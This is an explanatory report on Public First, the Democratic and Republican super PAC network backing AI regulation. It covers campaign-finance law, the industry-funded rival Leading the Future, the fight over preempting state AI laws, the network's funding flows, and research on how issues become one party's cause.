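# Public First and Its Democratic and Republican Super PACs for AI Regulation

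## What is a super PAC, and how did AI regulation come to have them?

Public First is an American political network that works to elect candidates who want stronger rules for artificial intelligence (AI). Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, launched it in November 2025. It campaigns through two super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. One supports Democratic candidates and the other supports Republicans. Its main rival, Leading the Future, also campaigns through super PACs, but favours light federal rules and gets most of its money from technology investors and executives. Leading the Future started first and borrowed its method from the cryptocurrency industry, which had used it in the 2024 elections.

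### The legal forms

American law caps what one person may give a candidate for Congress, at $7,000 according to the blog Astral Codex Ten in the autumn of 2025. The cap does not apply to contributions to a super PAC, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections but may not give money to candidates or parties. The Congressional Research Service, in *Super PACs in Federal Elections*, traces super PACs to January 2010, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* that companies and unions could spend without limit on elections. A later case, *SpeechNow*, and decisions by the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the agency that oversees campaign finance, allowed committees to pool unlimited contributions for that purpose. Super PACs must report their donors to the FEC.

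Most of what a super PAC buys counts as an independent expenditure. The FEC's *Super PACs and Other Independent Expenditure Filers* defines this as spending on messages that expressly call for the election or defeat of a named federal candidate, and that no candidate, campaign or party has requested, suggested or helped to plan. A super PAC can therefore run television ads for a candidate, but it cannot ask the candidate's campaign what the ads should say.

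The other common vehicle is the 501(c)(4), a nonprofit named after a section of the tax code. It may do some political work as long as politics is not its main activity. Such groups can take unlimited money from companies without disclosing their names, as the consumer group Public Citizen explains in *Cryptobros United*, a critical report on crypto's campaign spending. They often run issue advertisements, which promote a policy or praise an official's stand without asking for a vote. A 501(c)(4) can also give to a super PAC, which then reports the nonprofit as its donor, so the public may not learn who gave the nonprofit the money.

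Outside groups of this kind get more for their money in primaries, where each party picks its candidate, than in general elections. The best evidence comes from Kalla and Broockman's *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2017), which pooled 40 field experiments on real campaigns and added nine new ones. Their best estimate of the effect of campaign contact on candidate choice in general elections is zero. Contact many months ahead sometimes moved voters, but the effect had usually faded by election day. They did find that contact persuaded voters in primaries and ballot measures. They attribute the difference to party labels. In a general election, voters who know nothing else about a candidate still know the party, and most voters follow it. In a primary all the candidates have the same label, so advertising can sway voters more easily. The evidence was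 strongest for mail, telephone calls and canvassing, and thinner for television and online advertising, where super PACs put most of their money.

Primaries also draw fewer voters, so there are fewer people to reach. The two parties' main super PACs for House races rarely spend large sums before the general election, according to Axios' *How AI, crypto and AIPAC are ending political careers* (2026), so a group with a few million dollars can be the biggest spender in a primary. In a district that one party always wins, that party's primary in effect chooses the member of Congress.

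Spending more does not guarantee a win. In Michigan's 2026 Democratic Senate primary, Haley Stevens and her allies outspent Abdul El-Sayed's side on television and radio by $52 million to $5.2 million, and El-Sayed won by a point. In Minnesota's, Peggy Flanagan won by 20 points even though the other side had about four times as much advertising as hers. Axios' *In 2026, money doesn't always matter* (2026) reports both sets of figures. After the Illinois primaries that March, Barton (2026) concluded in *Illinois’ Democratic Primaries* that outside money wins most reliably where the local party is divided and is less effective where governors, unions and party networks back one candidate. The size of the race probably matters too. Eth argues in *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape* that the first money in a primary, which makes a candidate's name known, does more than the money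 that follows. An obscure candidate for an open House seat has more to gain from that first money than a statewide figure whom voters already know.

### What the crypto industry did in 2024

Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC, grew out of a fight over regulation. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial markets regulator, had charged several large crypto firms with breaking securities law, and the firms wanted friendlier rules from Congress. By the spring of 2024, Fairshake and its two affiliates, one for each party, had raised $102 million. About two-thirds of that came from the companies Coinbase and Ripple and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to Public Citizen. The total for the election reached $260 million, according to Astral Codex Ten.

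Fairshake and its affiliates spent money to support the crypto industry's allies and oppose its critics in both parties. One affiliate spent $2.4 million supporting Shomari Figures, a Democrat running for the House in Alabama whose website welcomed digital assets. Another spent $3 million supporting Jim Justice, a Republican running for the Senate in West Virginia. Fairshake spent $10 million opposing Katie Porter, a Democratic congresswoman who lost the Senate primary in California.

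The advertisements against Porter attacked her as untrustworthy. Neither they nor the one for Justice mentioned crypto. Public Citizen cites polling in which only about 17% of Americans had ever used cryptocurrency and three-quarters of those who had heard of it did not trust it, so an advertisement that openly argued for crypto might well have lost votes. As Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported, Fairshake made an exception late in the Porter race by aiming digital advertisements at crypto owners, who did care about the issue.

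Fairshake's spending against Porter was a warning to other politicians. A former Coinbase employee told the *New Yorker* that the group had almost no interest in explaining crypto and was about "hitting politicians where they are most sensitive—reelection", according to Axios' *Silicon Valley's political muscles* (2024). Fairshake picks a race and spends heavily on whatever subject will hurt the target. When the target loses, voters may never learn what the dispute was about, but every officeholder knows who paid and why, and most of them will then avoid the dispute without anyone having to spend money on them. Porter suited this purpose well because she favoured strict financial regulation but had taken no real position on crypto, according to Mueller's *Did crypto get unlikely help becoming a campaign kingmaker?* (2025). The $10 million in attacks on her made even mild suspicion of crypto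 look dangerous.

Some politicians responded to Fairshake by taking friendlier positions on crypto. In Maryland, the two leading Democrats for an open Senate seat had shown little interest in the subject, but both expressed pro-crypto views after Fairshake promised to spend there. In Ohio, a Fairshake affiliate spent $40 million to help the Republican Bernie Moreno beat Democratic Senator Sherrod Brown, a blunt critic of the industry. When Brown ran again in 2026, his campaign promised an open mind and called crypto part of the American economy, Ackley reports in *Crypto Super PAC Draws Notice, Fear With Huge Campaign War Chest*. The year Brown lost, Fairshake's committees also spent about $20 million to help two Democrats, Ruben Gallego and Elissa Slotkin, win Senate seats, which made it hard for Democrats to dismiss the group as a Republican front.

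It is much less certain how many results the money changed. Mueller found that 61 of the 65 congressional races Fairshake's committees entered also had spending from AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobby, or its employees. People with knowledge of Fairshake's deliberations told her that it had followed AIPAC into races it expected to win, partly for the headlines. Fairshake called that false, and since AIPAC endorsed 361 candidates, a lot of overlap was bound to happen anyway. Porter finished third and might have lost anyway. Brown lost a general election in a state that Donald Trump carried, where Kalla and Broockman would expect advertising to have the least effect. The method can still work despite these doubts, because a senator who cannot tell whether Trump or Fairshake beat Brown has a reason to avoid provoking Fairshake.

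### The fight over state AI laws

By 2025 the technology industry had a second regulatory problem, because Congress had passed no general law on AI and the states were writing their own. Nearly 100 state AI laws were in force that July and nearly 1,000 more were pending, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. The industry responded by seeking preemption, a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject. Congress can set one national standard that replaces state rules or, in a milder form, set a floor and let stricter state laws stand. A moratorium is the bluntest form, because it stops state regulation without necessarily replacing it with a federal rule.

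House Republicans passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation in the spring of 2025 as part of Trump's tax and spending bill. In the Senate, Republicans on the Commerce Committee, under Ted Cruz of Texas, tied it to federal money for broadband. In the committee's *Investing in AI and Beating China in the AI Race*, they argued that one state should not be able to set AI rules for the whole country, and that a patchwork of conflicting laws would hand the lead to China. Opponents replied that states would have to stop enforcing existing protections. Duffy, in *US Senate votes to strike controversial AI regulation moratorium*, gives laws on sexually explicit and political deepfakes as examples. The Republicans attached their condition to a new $500 million fund, but Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, said the wording put $42 billion at risk.

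Seventeen Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general opposed the provision. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, worked out a compromise with Cruz that would have cut the ban to five years and exempted some laws. She then abandoned the compromise and joined Cantwell in moving to strike the entire provision. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike it on 1 July 2025.

The 99 senators who voted to strike the ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation included some who had wanted it, such as Cruz, who joined the majority once his compromise had collapsed. The vote also left room for a national law. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Cantwell welcomed the result partly as a chance to write a federal framework.

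### Leading the Future

Eight weeks later, in August 2025, the industry turned to elections. Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025) contains the launch statement of the new group, Leading the Future, which announced more than $100 million in initial commitments. Its backers included Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm of Fairshake's two investors, along with OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale, and the AI search company Perplexity. The group would run super PACs and 501(c)(4)s together, work in both primaries and general elections, and support or oppose candidates of either party based on their position on AI. Meta, the owner of Facebook, set up its own super PAC in California at about the same time.

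Leading the Future openly drew on the example of Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC. Andreessen Horowitz had been among Fairshake's largest donors, and Josh Vlasto, one of Leading the Future's two leaders, was also Fairshake's spokesman. Vlasto had worked for the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer, while his partner, Zac Moffatt, ran a Republican consulting firm. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) notes in *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million* that Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI had both supported the failed moratorium. The group saw itself as on the defensive, with Vlasto and Moffatt describing a "vast force" trying to slow AI down and calling their network the counterforce.

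Leading the Future kept Fairshake's rule about advertisements. Its ads would discuss subjects such as the economy and immigration, and need not mention AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). A separate nonprofit, Build American AI, would make the argument about AI itself, running issue advertisements for federal regulation. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported that the nonprofit did not have to name its donors.

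On 17 November 2025 the group named its first target, Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly who was running in a crowded primary for a House seat in New York City. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, a state bill that would make the largest AI companies publish plans for preventing serious misuse, such as help with biological weapons, and disclose serious incidents. The legislature had passed the bill, but the governor had not yet signed it. Vlasto and Moffatt called it an example of the patchwork that would let China win, in a statement that Newsio's *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat in opening shot* (2025) reproduces from CNBC. Bores used the attack in a fundraising appeal the same morning. Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, judged that the attack had helped Bores. He also saw a difference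 from Fairshake's campaign, since only a small minority of Americans owned crypto, whereas populist anger at the AI industry was growing faster than many in both parties had expected.

The next day, Trump revived preemption by calling on Congress to replace 50 state regimes with one federal standard, arguing that state overregulation threatened the investment driving the economy. States had kept introducing bills, and Republicans were now considering adding preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. On 19 November the White House circulated a six-page draft order against state AI laws (Hendrix, 2025, *White House Circulates Draft Executive Order Targeting State AI Laws*). Trump signed an order in December, but an order cannot do everything a statute can, and Congress did not pass a preemption statute. A year later, the House bill closest to what the industry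 wanted was being revised to let stronger state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

But in November 2025 the industry had the president's support, and on the 24th Leading the Future began a $10 million campaign for a national law. People who wanted stronger AI rules had no comparable sum to spend on elections. An earlier effort had depended on people around the crypto exchange FTX and collapsed with the company in 2022. In autumn 2025 the blog Astral Codex Ten, which is sympathetic to AI safety, was still asking readers to email the organisers of a new effort. It estimated that a thousand committed supporters, each giving candidates the legal maximum, could raise $7 million, about a fourteenth of what Leading the Future had announced on its first day.

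## Who founded Public First, and how do its committees fit together?

On 25 November 2025, the day after Leading the Future opened its campaign for a national law, Brad Carson and Chris Stewart announced an organisation to oppose it. They planned a nonprofit called Public First, which would argue for AI safeguards, and two super PACs, one for Democratic candidates and one for Republicans. They hoped to raise $50 million, about half of what Leading the Future had announced in August. Slashdot's *Two Former US Congressmen Announce Fundraising for Candidates Supporting AI Regulation* quotes their launch statement via *The Hill*. The founders promised to support candidates who would resist attempts to "buy their way out of sensible AI regulation" and called their opponents "anti-safeguard super PACs".

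Stewart said that this "isn't a partisan issue" and that the country needed meaningful oversight of AI. He argued that government had failed to act on earlier technologies and must not repeat the mistake. Carson pointed to polls that he said showed overwhelming support for guardrails. Urwin, in *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026*, quotes him at greater length on the dangers to "our children, jobs, national security, and humanity".

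Eth, writing about a week later, thought that $50 million might be enough to counter twice as much. He argued that politicians had always known AI companies could spend heavily on elections, so Leading the Future surprised them less than a well-funded group on the other side did. If both sides had money and most voters wanted regulation, a politician would usually do best to side with the voters. Eth based this forecast on opinion polls, before Public First had entered any races. Carson later described the network's purpose in similar terms, saying that "no elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards" (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026).

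The founders passed their goal quickly. Carson said in Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) that the nonprofit, by then called Public First Action, had more than $50 million by mid-April 2026. On 30 June it announced that it had raised more than $80 million, a quarter of it in the previous ten days. Both figures come from the group itself.

### The founders

Carson is a Democrat from a part of the country where Democrats no longer win. He represented eastern Oklahoma in the House for two terms, winning the second with 74% of the vote. A Republican won the same district with 74% in 2024. Carson ran for the Senate in 2004 and lost with 41%, though he ran seven points ahead of John Kerry, the party's presidential candidate, in the state. Roll Call's *Brad Carson’s latest role puts him in the fight over AI* reports that he later ran the Cherokee Nation's businesses,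 served in Iraq as a Navy weapons intelligence officer, worked at the Defense Department, taught at the University of Virginia and became president of the University of Tulsa.

While at Tulsa, Carson co-founded Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a technology policy nonprofit. He left the university in May 2025 to run ARI and its advocacy affiliate full time. ARI reports that its funders include philanthropies associated with the founders of eBay and Facebook. Through ARI, Carson has lobbied Congress against preemption and opposed Trump's order against state AI laws, so he already knew the congressional offices and the bills when he began raising money for elections.

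Carson also told Roll Call that AI's present harms weaken democratic institutions, which will leave them less able to deal with "misaligned" AI later. The present harms that worry voters include harm to children, discrimination by algorithms and students who let chatbots do their thinking. Misaligned AI means systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend, and AI safety researchers worry about losing control of them. On this view, a campaign about children and chatbots also serves the longer-term cause. A sceptic could answer that a law on children's chatbots may do nothing about control of advanced systems. Carson's argument depends on such laws leaving institutions better able to deal with misaligned AI.

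Stewart represented Utah in the House as a Republican and sat on the Intelligence Committee, which oversees the spy agencies, so he has the standing to present AI rules to Republicans as a matter of national security. In June 2026 he said the network's concerns were protecting children, defending American workers and keeping advanced technology from adversaries such as China, according to Axios. Republican candidates can support these goals without criticising business in general or praising Democratic state legislatures. Candidates who may have to disagree with a Republican president about AI companies can also point to Stewart as a former Republican colleague who does the same.

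### The four bodies

The name Public First causes some confusion because it has referred to two organizations. At the launch, the founders used it for their nonprofit, which now operates as Public First Action. It is also the legal name of a super PAC they registered in December.

Public First Action is the 501(c)(4), and Carson and Stewart lead it together. It collects most of the network's money and passes part of it to the super PACs. It can also run its own advertisements. The FEC's profile of the group, *Public First Action Inc*, lists it only as a filer of "electioneering communications". These are broadcast, cable or satellite advertisements that mention a federal candidate and reach the relevant voters within a set period before an election. A group can file reports on such advertisements without becoming a political committee, which would have to disclose its donors regularly.

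Carson leads Jobs and Democracy PAC, which supports Democrats, and Stewart leads Defending Our Values PAC, which supports Republicans. Citation Needed, a project that tracks election spending, lists the Republican committee as registered on 25 November 2025, the day of the launch. The Democratic committee's FEC number is 16 lower than the Republican committee's, so the two probably registered at almost the same time.

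Public First PAC, tied to neither party, followed on 12 December, according to Citation Needed. It collects money for other committees. Public First's second-quarter filing, *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), lists $4.9 million received since January, $4.3 million passed to other committees and about $77,000 spent on running costs. The PAC had still made no independent expenditures by 2 December 2026. A donor who wants to support the cause openly without choosing a party can give to Public First PAC and let its managers choose.

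The three super PACs are legally separate but disclose their connection. Defending Our Values PAC's *Statement of Organization* (2026), an amended registration form from January, lists the other two in the space for connected or affiliated bodies. It does not list Public First Action, the PAC's largest source of money. M'Liss Hadley, the treasurer who signed the form in Phoenix, also signs for Public First PAC. Jobs and Democracy PAC has its own treasurer, Jorge Badillo, and shares a Washington street address with Public First PAC.

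The network's first week of advertising, in February 2026, showed how the nonprofit and the super PACs divided their work. Public First Action, the nonprofit, paid for an advertisement in Tennessee promoting two bills by Senator Marsha Blackburn, one on children's online safety and one on a national AI framework. Blackburn was running for governor, but the advertisement was about her legislation. Defending Our Values PAC advertised in Nebraska for Senator Pete Ricketts, who was up for re-election. Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026) reported both campaigns.

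### From a donor to an advertisement

No public record identifies a donor to Public First Action unless the donor announces the gift. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, announced its $20 million gift. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) reported in June that the network has received millions more from people whose identities are not public.

When Public First Action passes money to a super PAC, the amount and the date become public, but the original donor's name does not. Citation Needed's *Public First*, which is critical of the network, lists transfers from the nonprofit, including $1.5 million each on 23 and 24 February 2026 and $3 million on 16 April. The committees have spelled the nonprofit's name in more than one way, so databases show it as two donors, and readers must add the entries together to find its total.

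The sums below run through 30 September 2026 and come from Transformer, a publication about the politics of AI that draws its figures from FEC filings. The sums for the Democratic committee are from its *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), and those for the Republican one are from its *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026).

| Committee | From Public First Action | From Public First PAC | Total raised |
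|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | $15.40 million | $4.05 million | $20.74 million |
| Defending Our Values PAC | $7.94 million | $0.30 million | $8.41 million |
| Public First PAC | $1.00 million | – | $4.91 million |

Both party committees depend almost entirely on the rest of the network. About 94% of the Democratic committee's money and 98% of the Republican committee's came from Public First Action or Public First PAC. This dependence lets the founders decide fairly late how much each committee should have. By the end of September, they had sent the Democratic committee more than twice as much as the Republican one.

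Public First Action itself transferred about $24.3 million to the super PACs, less than a third of the $80 million it said it had raised by June. It may have spent the rest on issue advertisements, staff or work in state races, or kept it in the bank, but the super PACs' filings don't show which. The donors behind the $24.3 million are also unknown. Anthropic gave its $20 million on the condition that nobody use it to influence federal elections, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*. If Public First Action kept to that condition, the money it sent to the super PACs came from other donors. Transformer made this point in the spring, when the transfers stood at $5.5 million, and found it ironic that a group campaigning for transparency from AI companies kept its own donors secret. Public First Action told Transformer that its policy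 is not to comment on donors.

Donors who give directly to a super PAC are much easier to identify, because the committee must publish their name, employer and occupation, along with the date and amount of each gift. Anyone can look up the $1 million that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave Public First PAC on 4 May 2026. Transformer reports that Public First PAC sent $2 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC on 12 June, but readers cannot tell whose money it was because the PAC holds its donors' gifts in the same account.

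The public can see in detail how the super PACs finally spend the money. In a filing of 10 June 2026, Jobs and Democracy PAC (2026) reported paying the firm Bryson Gillette $212,520 for television time and $209,269 for digital advertising in support of Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman whom Leading the Future had made its first target. On the Republican side, Defending Our Values PAC's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) covers one week in late May and early June. The committee paid the firm ColdSpark $197,728 for mailers supporting John Cowan in a Georgia runoff. It also spent $41,548 on each of three mailings for Celeste Maloy, a congresswoman in Utah, and $10,421 on producing a television advertisement for her. With each report, the treasurer certifies under penalty of perjury that the committee did not coordinate the spending with the candidate.

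Committees have to report large purchases of this kind within 48 hours, or within 24 hours in the last weeks before an election, so reporters and rival campaigns can track the spending during a race. In July 2026, the FEC questioned Jobs and Democracy PAC about the timing of some of its 48-hour reports. In the PAC's *Response to Request for Additional Information* (2026), Badillo acknowledged the concern and said the committee had introduced new procedures for its staff and vendors.

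The advertisements carry the name Jobs and Democracy PAC or Defending Our Values PAC, and neither name includes AI. To learn that the committee entered the race because of AI, a voter would have to look up its filings, which list Public First Action as its main donor.

### The platform and the questionnaire

Public First Action wants the companies that build the most advanced AI models to disclose enough for outsiders to judge the risks, and it lists "Accountability and Transparency" first among the policy issues on its website. It supports export controls that would keep advanced AI chips from China and other rivals. It also wants rules against the most serious near-term misuse of AI, such as help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. It opposes federal preemption of state AI laws unless Congress replaces them with stronger rules.

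The condition on preemption matters because Leading the Future also says it wants a federal standard, so the two networks could support bills with the same description. Leading the Future's leaders, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, told Axios that they choose candidates for their commitment to a national framework that creates jobs and protects users, families and communities. Public First Action usually replies that Leading the Future publicly asks for a federal standard while privately fighting regulation. Public First Action does not object to every national framework. Its first advertisement promoted Blackburn's TRUMP America AI Act, which would write Trump's call for one into law. The two networks disagree over how much a federal law would require of AI companies and what would happen to stricter state laws.

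In February 2026 Public First Action sent a questionnaire to candidates for the House, the Senate, governor and state attorney general. Including the state offices made sense for a group concerned with preemption, since governors sign or veto state AI laws and attorneys general enforce them. The questions covered transparency, child protection, effects on jobs, national security risks, whistleblower protection and how federal and state governments should share the work of governing AI. According to Axios, the group also hoped to make AI a normal campaign subject that candidates would have to prepare for, as they do for taxes or health care. Carson had earlier told Roll Call that he and Stewart would support candidates who thought that the United States "shouldn't sell our best chips to China" and that AI needed reasonable guardrails.

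Chip controls are the easiest part of the platform for a Republican to adopt, because they restrict a technology company's sales in order to weaken China. Ricketts, the first candidate Defending Our Values PAC advertised for, was known for wanting to limit foreign adversaries' access to AI chips. Transparency rules are closer to what Democrats were already doing in the states, such as Bores with his RAISE Act. Whistleblower protection probably also appeals more to Democrats, who are generally more willing to give employees rights against their companies.

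Children's safety and jobs appeal strongly to both parties. Carson expects them to be the worries that eventually push Congress to act, and Stewart named both in his June statement. Urwin cites a Pew Research Center survey in which half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI's growing role in daily life, and the share was almost the same among Republicans and Democrats. Rules on biological weapons and cyberattacks also fit both parties' security concerns, although they are further from most voters' experience.

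Preemption is a harder issue for Republicans than for Democrats. Democrats in New York and California have state laws to defend that their own party passed. Many Republicans, including the governors who opposed the moratorium, also believe that states should govern themselves. But a Republican in Congress who defends state AI laws has to oppose Trump. Blackburn had partly defended state laws and partly sided with Trump. She helped strike the moratorium, then offered a national framework in a bill with the president's name in its title.

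## How does an issue become one party's cause, and was that happening to AI safety?

Blackburn could side with the states in one fight and with Trump in the next partly because Republican voters did not yet see AI rules as a Democratic cause. If they did, a Republican who voted for such rules would look disloyal, whatever the bill contained. Partisan coding is the process by which voters and politicians come to see an issue as belonging to one party. Most voters begin without firm views. One party supplies the cause's visible champions and donors, and the other party's leaders attack it. Voters then follow their own leaders, and a legislator who still crosses over risks losing the next primary.

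### How voters come to follow their party

Most people have not thought much about most issues. In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*, an influential account of public opinion, the political scientist John Zaller argues that people rarely hold fixed attitudes on specific issues. When a pollster asks, they put an answer together from whatever ideas come to mind most easily. Many of those ideas come from politicians through the news, and people tend to keep the ones they heard from politicians they trust. Relying on trusted politicians is sensible, since nobody can study every bill, but it makes opinion on technical subjects easy to change.

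Many Americans did not understand climate change in the 1990s. *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (Guber, 2017) reports that in a 1997 Pew survey, 38% of Americans could not say even roughly what the greenhouse effect was, and some of them thought it was a new architectural style. AI safety is probably no easier to understand. Many people have used a chatbot, but that tells them little about whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon.

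A leader can change his followers' minds very quickly. In the summer of 1971, President Richard Nixon, a Republican, went on television to impose wage and price controls, which his administration had until then opposed. Researchers at Columbia University were surveying political activists at the time. *The mainstream and polarization effects* (Zaller, 1992) recounts that support for controls among Republican activists rose from 37% to 82% almost overnight. Democratic activists had mostly favoured controls already and hardly moved. The general public became about 10 points more favourable over the following weeks, so the people who followed politics most closely moved furthest. Commentators of all persuasions also backed Nixon, which is rare for a president.

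Voters may also agree with their leaders because they picked leaders who already shared their views. Gabriel Lenz tried to separate the two explanations with repeated interviews of the same people, which show whether the opinion or the choice of candidate came first. In a 2012 article for YouGov about his book *Follow the Leader?*, he reported that voters usually choose a candidate for some other reason, such as the state of the economy, and then adopt that candidate's policies. He found this pattern in American, British, Canadian and Dutch elections.

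Lenz also gave an example from a single poll, in which 74% of people who thought abortion should always be legal approved of how Barack Obama was handling the war in Afghanistan, compared with 14% of those who thought abortion should never be legal. The two issues are unrelated, and the pattern appeared only among the roughly 60% of respondents who knew where the parties stood on abortion. This is weaker evidence than the repeated interviews, because people who know the parties' positions also follow politics more closely and might hold more consistent views anyway.

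Zaller later narrowed the theory in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (2012). He called Lenz's evidence for leaders' influence perhaps the most ironclad yet, but pointed to another of Lenz's findings, that voters give the opinions they adopt from leaders little weight when they choose a candidate. A Republican who takes Trump's view that AI rules are a bad idea, and says so to a pollster, may never base a vote on it.

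A legislator can have reason to fear crossing party lines on an issue even when most of the party's voters have no opinion on it. Zaller argues that interest groups and activists with strong views on particular policies play a large part in choosing a party's candidates. In a low-turnout primary, a small group angry about one issue, or a donor who can pay for advertisements on a different one, can put an incumbent at risk.

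Leaders also cannot move every opinion. Zaller lists fear of communism and hatred of taxes among the attitudes that politicians mostly had to work around. *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* (Tesler, 2017) found that conservatives' doubts about climate change depended heavily on what they heard from political leaders, while their doubts about evolution did not. If parents' worries about chatbots and children are more like the doubts about evolution, Republican leaders may have trouble talking their voters out of them. Worries about losing control of advanced AI seem easier to shift, since hardly anyone has experienced the danger directly.

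### What happened to climate change

Both parties once supported protecting the environment. The Senate passed the Clean Air Act amendments of 1970 without a vote against. Only one member of the House, a Nebraska Republican, declined to support them, and he lost a primary later that year. The House passed further amendments in 1990 by 401 to 25. One cosponsor was Jim Inhofe, an Oklahoma Republican who, as a senator in 2015, threw a snowball on the Senate floor to cast doubt on global warming. Guber tells both stories.

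Gallup has asked Americans since 1997 whether the effects of global warming have already begun. The table gives the share of each party's supporters who said yes. The figures for 1997 and 2008 come from Gallup (2008), those for 2025 from Gallup's *Record-High 48% Call Global Warming a Serious Threat* and those for March 2026 from Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.*

| Year | Republicans | Democrats | Gap |
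|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 47% | 46% | 1 point |
| 2008 | 41% | 76% | 35 points |
| 2025 | 31% | 91% | 60 points |
| 2026 | 28% | 82% | 54 points |

Most of the change in the first eleven years came from Democrats, who rose by 30 points while Republicans fell by 6. A campaigner who looked only at the rising national average might have missed that nearly all the new believers were on one side, and that the Republicans whose votes a climate law needed had become more suspicious. The share of Republicans who thought the news exaggerated global warming rose from 34% to 59% over the same period.

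Politicians began to divide over climate change before their voters did. Guber describes how conservatives fought the Kyoto Protocol, the treaty to limit greenhouse gases, between 1990 and 1997 by attacking its cost and the science behind it. In 1997, Republican and Democratic voters still gave the same answer to Gallup's question. In 2002, consultants were coaching Republican candidates on how to oppose climate policy without offending too many voters. By 2013, the average Democrat and the average Republican in Congress were more than 70 points apart on the League of Conservation Voters' environmental scorecard.

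When Mitt Romney, running for president, told a New Hampshire audience that he accepted the basic science of climate change, he was told this was "political suicide" for a Republican. He won the nomination anyway, so the warning overstated the danger. But such warnings can still keep other politicians quiet, since most of them have less money and fame than Romney.

Why Republicans turned away is still in dispute. One explanation is opposition from those who stood to lose from regulation. Guber reports that the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio alarmed conservative foundations and think tanks, which then organised against international environmental rules. Another explanation is that the cause's own champions did much to drive Republicans away. Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, combined nearly 200 opinion polls with a computer analysis of news coverage and found that climate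 scepticism followed messages from party leaders, especially Democrats. They also ran an experiment on 3,000 Americans to test whether such messages cause the change. They argue that Republicans became more sceptical partly because Democrats were telling them to worry. An essay from the Breakthrough Institute supports this explanation, arguing that mainstream conservative news outlets carried a more mixed message than people usually assume.

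The two explanations can both be true, and neither is complete. Voters on the left also worried more about climate change than voters on the right in Australia, Canada, Germany and Britain, according to a 2015 Pew survey that Guber cites, and American Democrats can hardly account for all of that. International agreements and limits on industry probably appeal more to the left in most countries. But Merkley and Stecula's finding is more awkward for anyone promoting AI rules, because a well-known Democrat who campaigns hard for AI safety could put Republicans off it even if no Republican leader speaks against it.

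### What one-party support costs in Congress

In practice, most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, the number required to end debate. Democrats and their allies held 47 seats at the end of 2025, so a federal AI safety law would have needed at least 13 Republicans. If Trump vetoed it, an override would take two-thirds of each chamber, including at least 20 Republican senators. Even after a very good election, a party can fall short of both thresholds.

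The same rule helps people who only want to block a bill. Forty-one senators can block an ordinary preemption bill, and the Democrats had more than that on their own. The industry's allies therefore turned to bills that are harder to block, first the 2025 budget bill, which needed only a simple majority, and then the defence bill. Even so, if AI safety became one party's cause, it would do more harm to the new federal safety law Public First wanted than to the defence of existing state laws, which it also wanted.

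A party that cannot pass a law can act through the president, but the next president can undo what that president did. Joe Biden signed an order in October 2023 that made developers of the most powerful AI models share safety test results with the government. Trump revoked it on the day he returned to office. Climate policy has gone back and forth the same way under Obama, Trump and Biden. A company that expects the rules to last only until the next election has less reason to change how it builds its products.

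### What voters thought about AI in 2025

Voters' opinions of AI, politicians' positions on it and voters' trust in one party to handle it can each change independently. In 1997, for example, voters of both parties agreed about global warming while their politicians increasingly disagreed. A poll that finds Democrats and Republicans equally worried about AI is encouraging for a bipartisan campaign, but it cannot rule out that the issue has started to become one party's cause.

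The near-equal worry in the Pew survey that Urwin cited is an example. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that Republicans had been the more worried party since 2021, but the share of them who were more concerned than excited fell 9 points between 2023 and June 2025, to 50%. The Democrats' share rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in June 2025. The parties were nearly level because their levels of concern had moved in opposite directions since 2023, and if these trends continued, Democrats would soon be clearly more worried.

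Other surveys had found the same shift. *Support for AI Development* (2024), a project that polls Americans daily, found that from December 2024 Republicans supported AI development more than Democrats did. It suggests that people may like a powerful new technology better when their own party controls the government. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, the share of voters who were extremely or very worried about AI had risen 7 points in two years, but 10 points among Democrats and 13 among liberals, according to Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025). The gap kept growing. Axios' *GOP embraces AI over Dems* (2026) reported in May that 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats told a Harris poll their opinion of AI had improved over the past year.

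Who holds power also seems to affect whom people trust to regulate, so a Democrat could want strict AI rules but not want the Trump administration to write them. Anderson and Bishop report that in March 2025, two months into Trump's term, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. For the European Union, the figures were a third of Republicans and 54% of Democrats.

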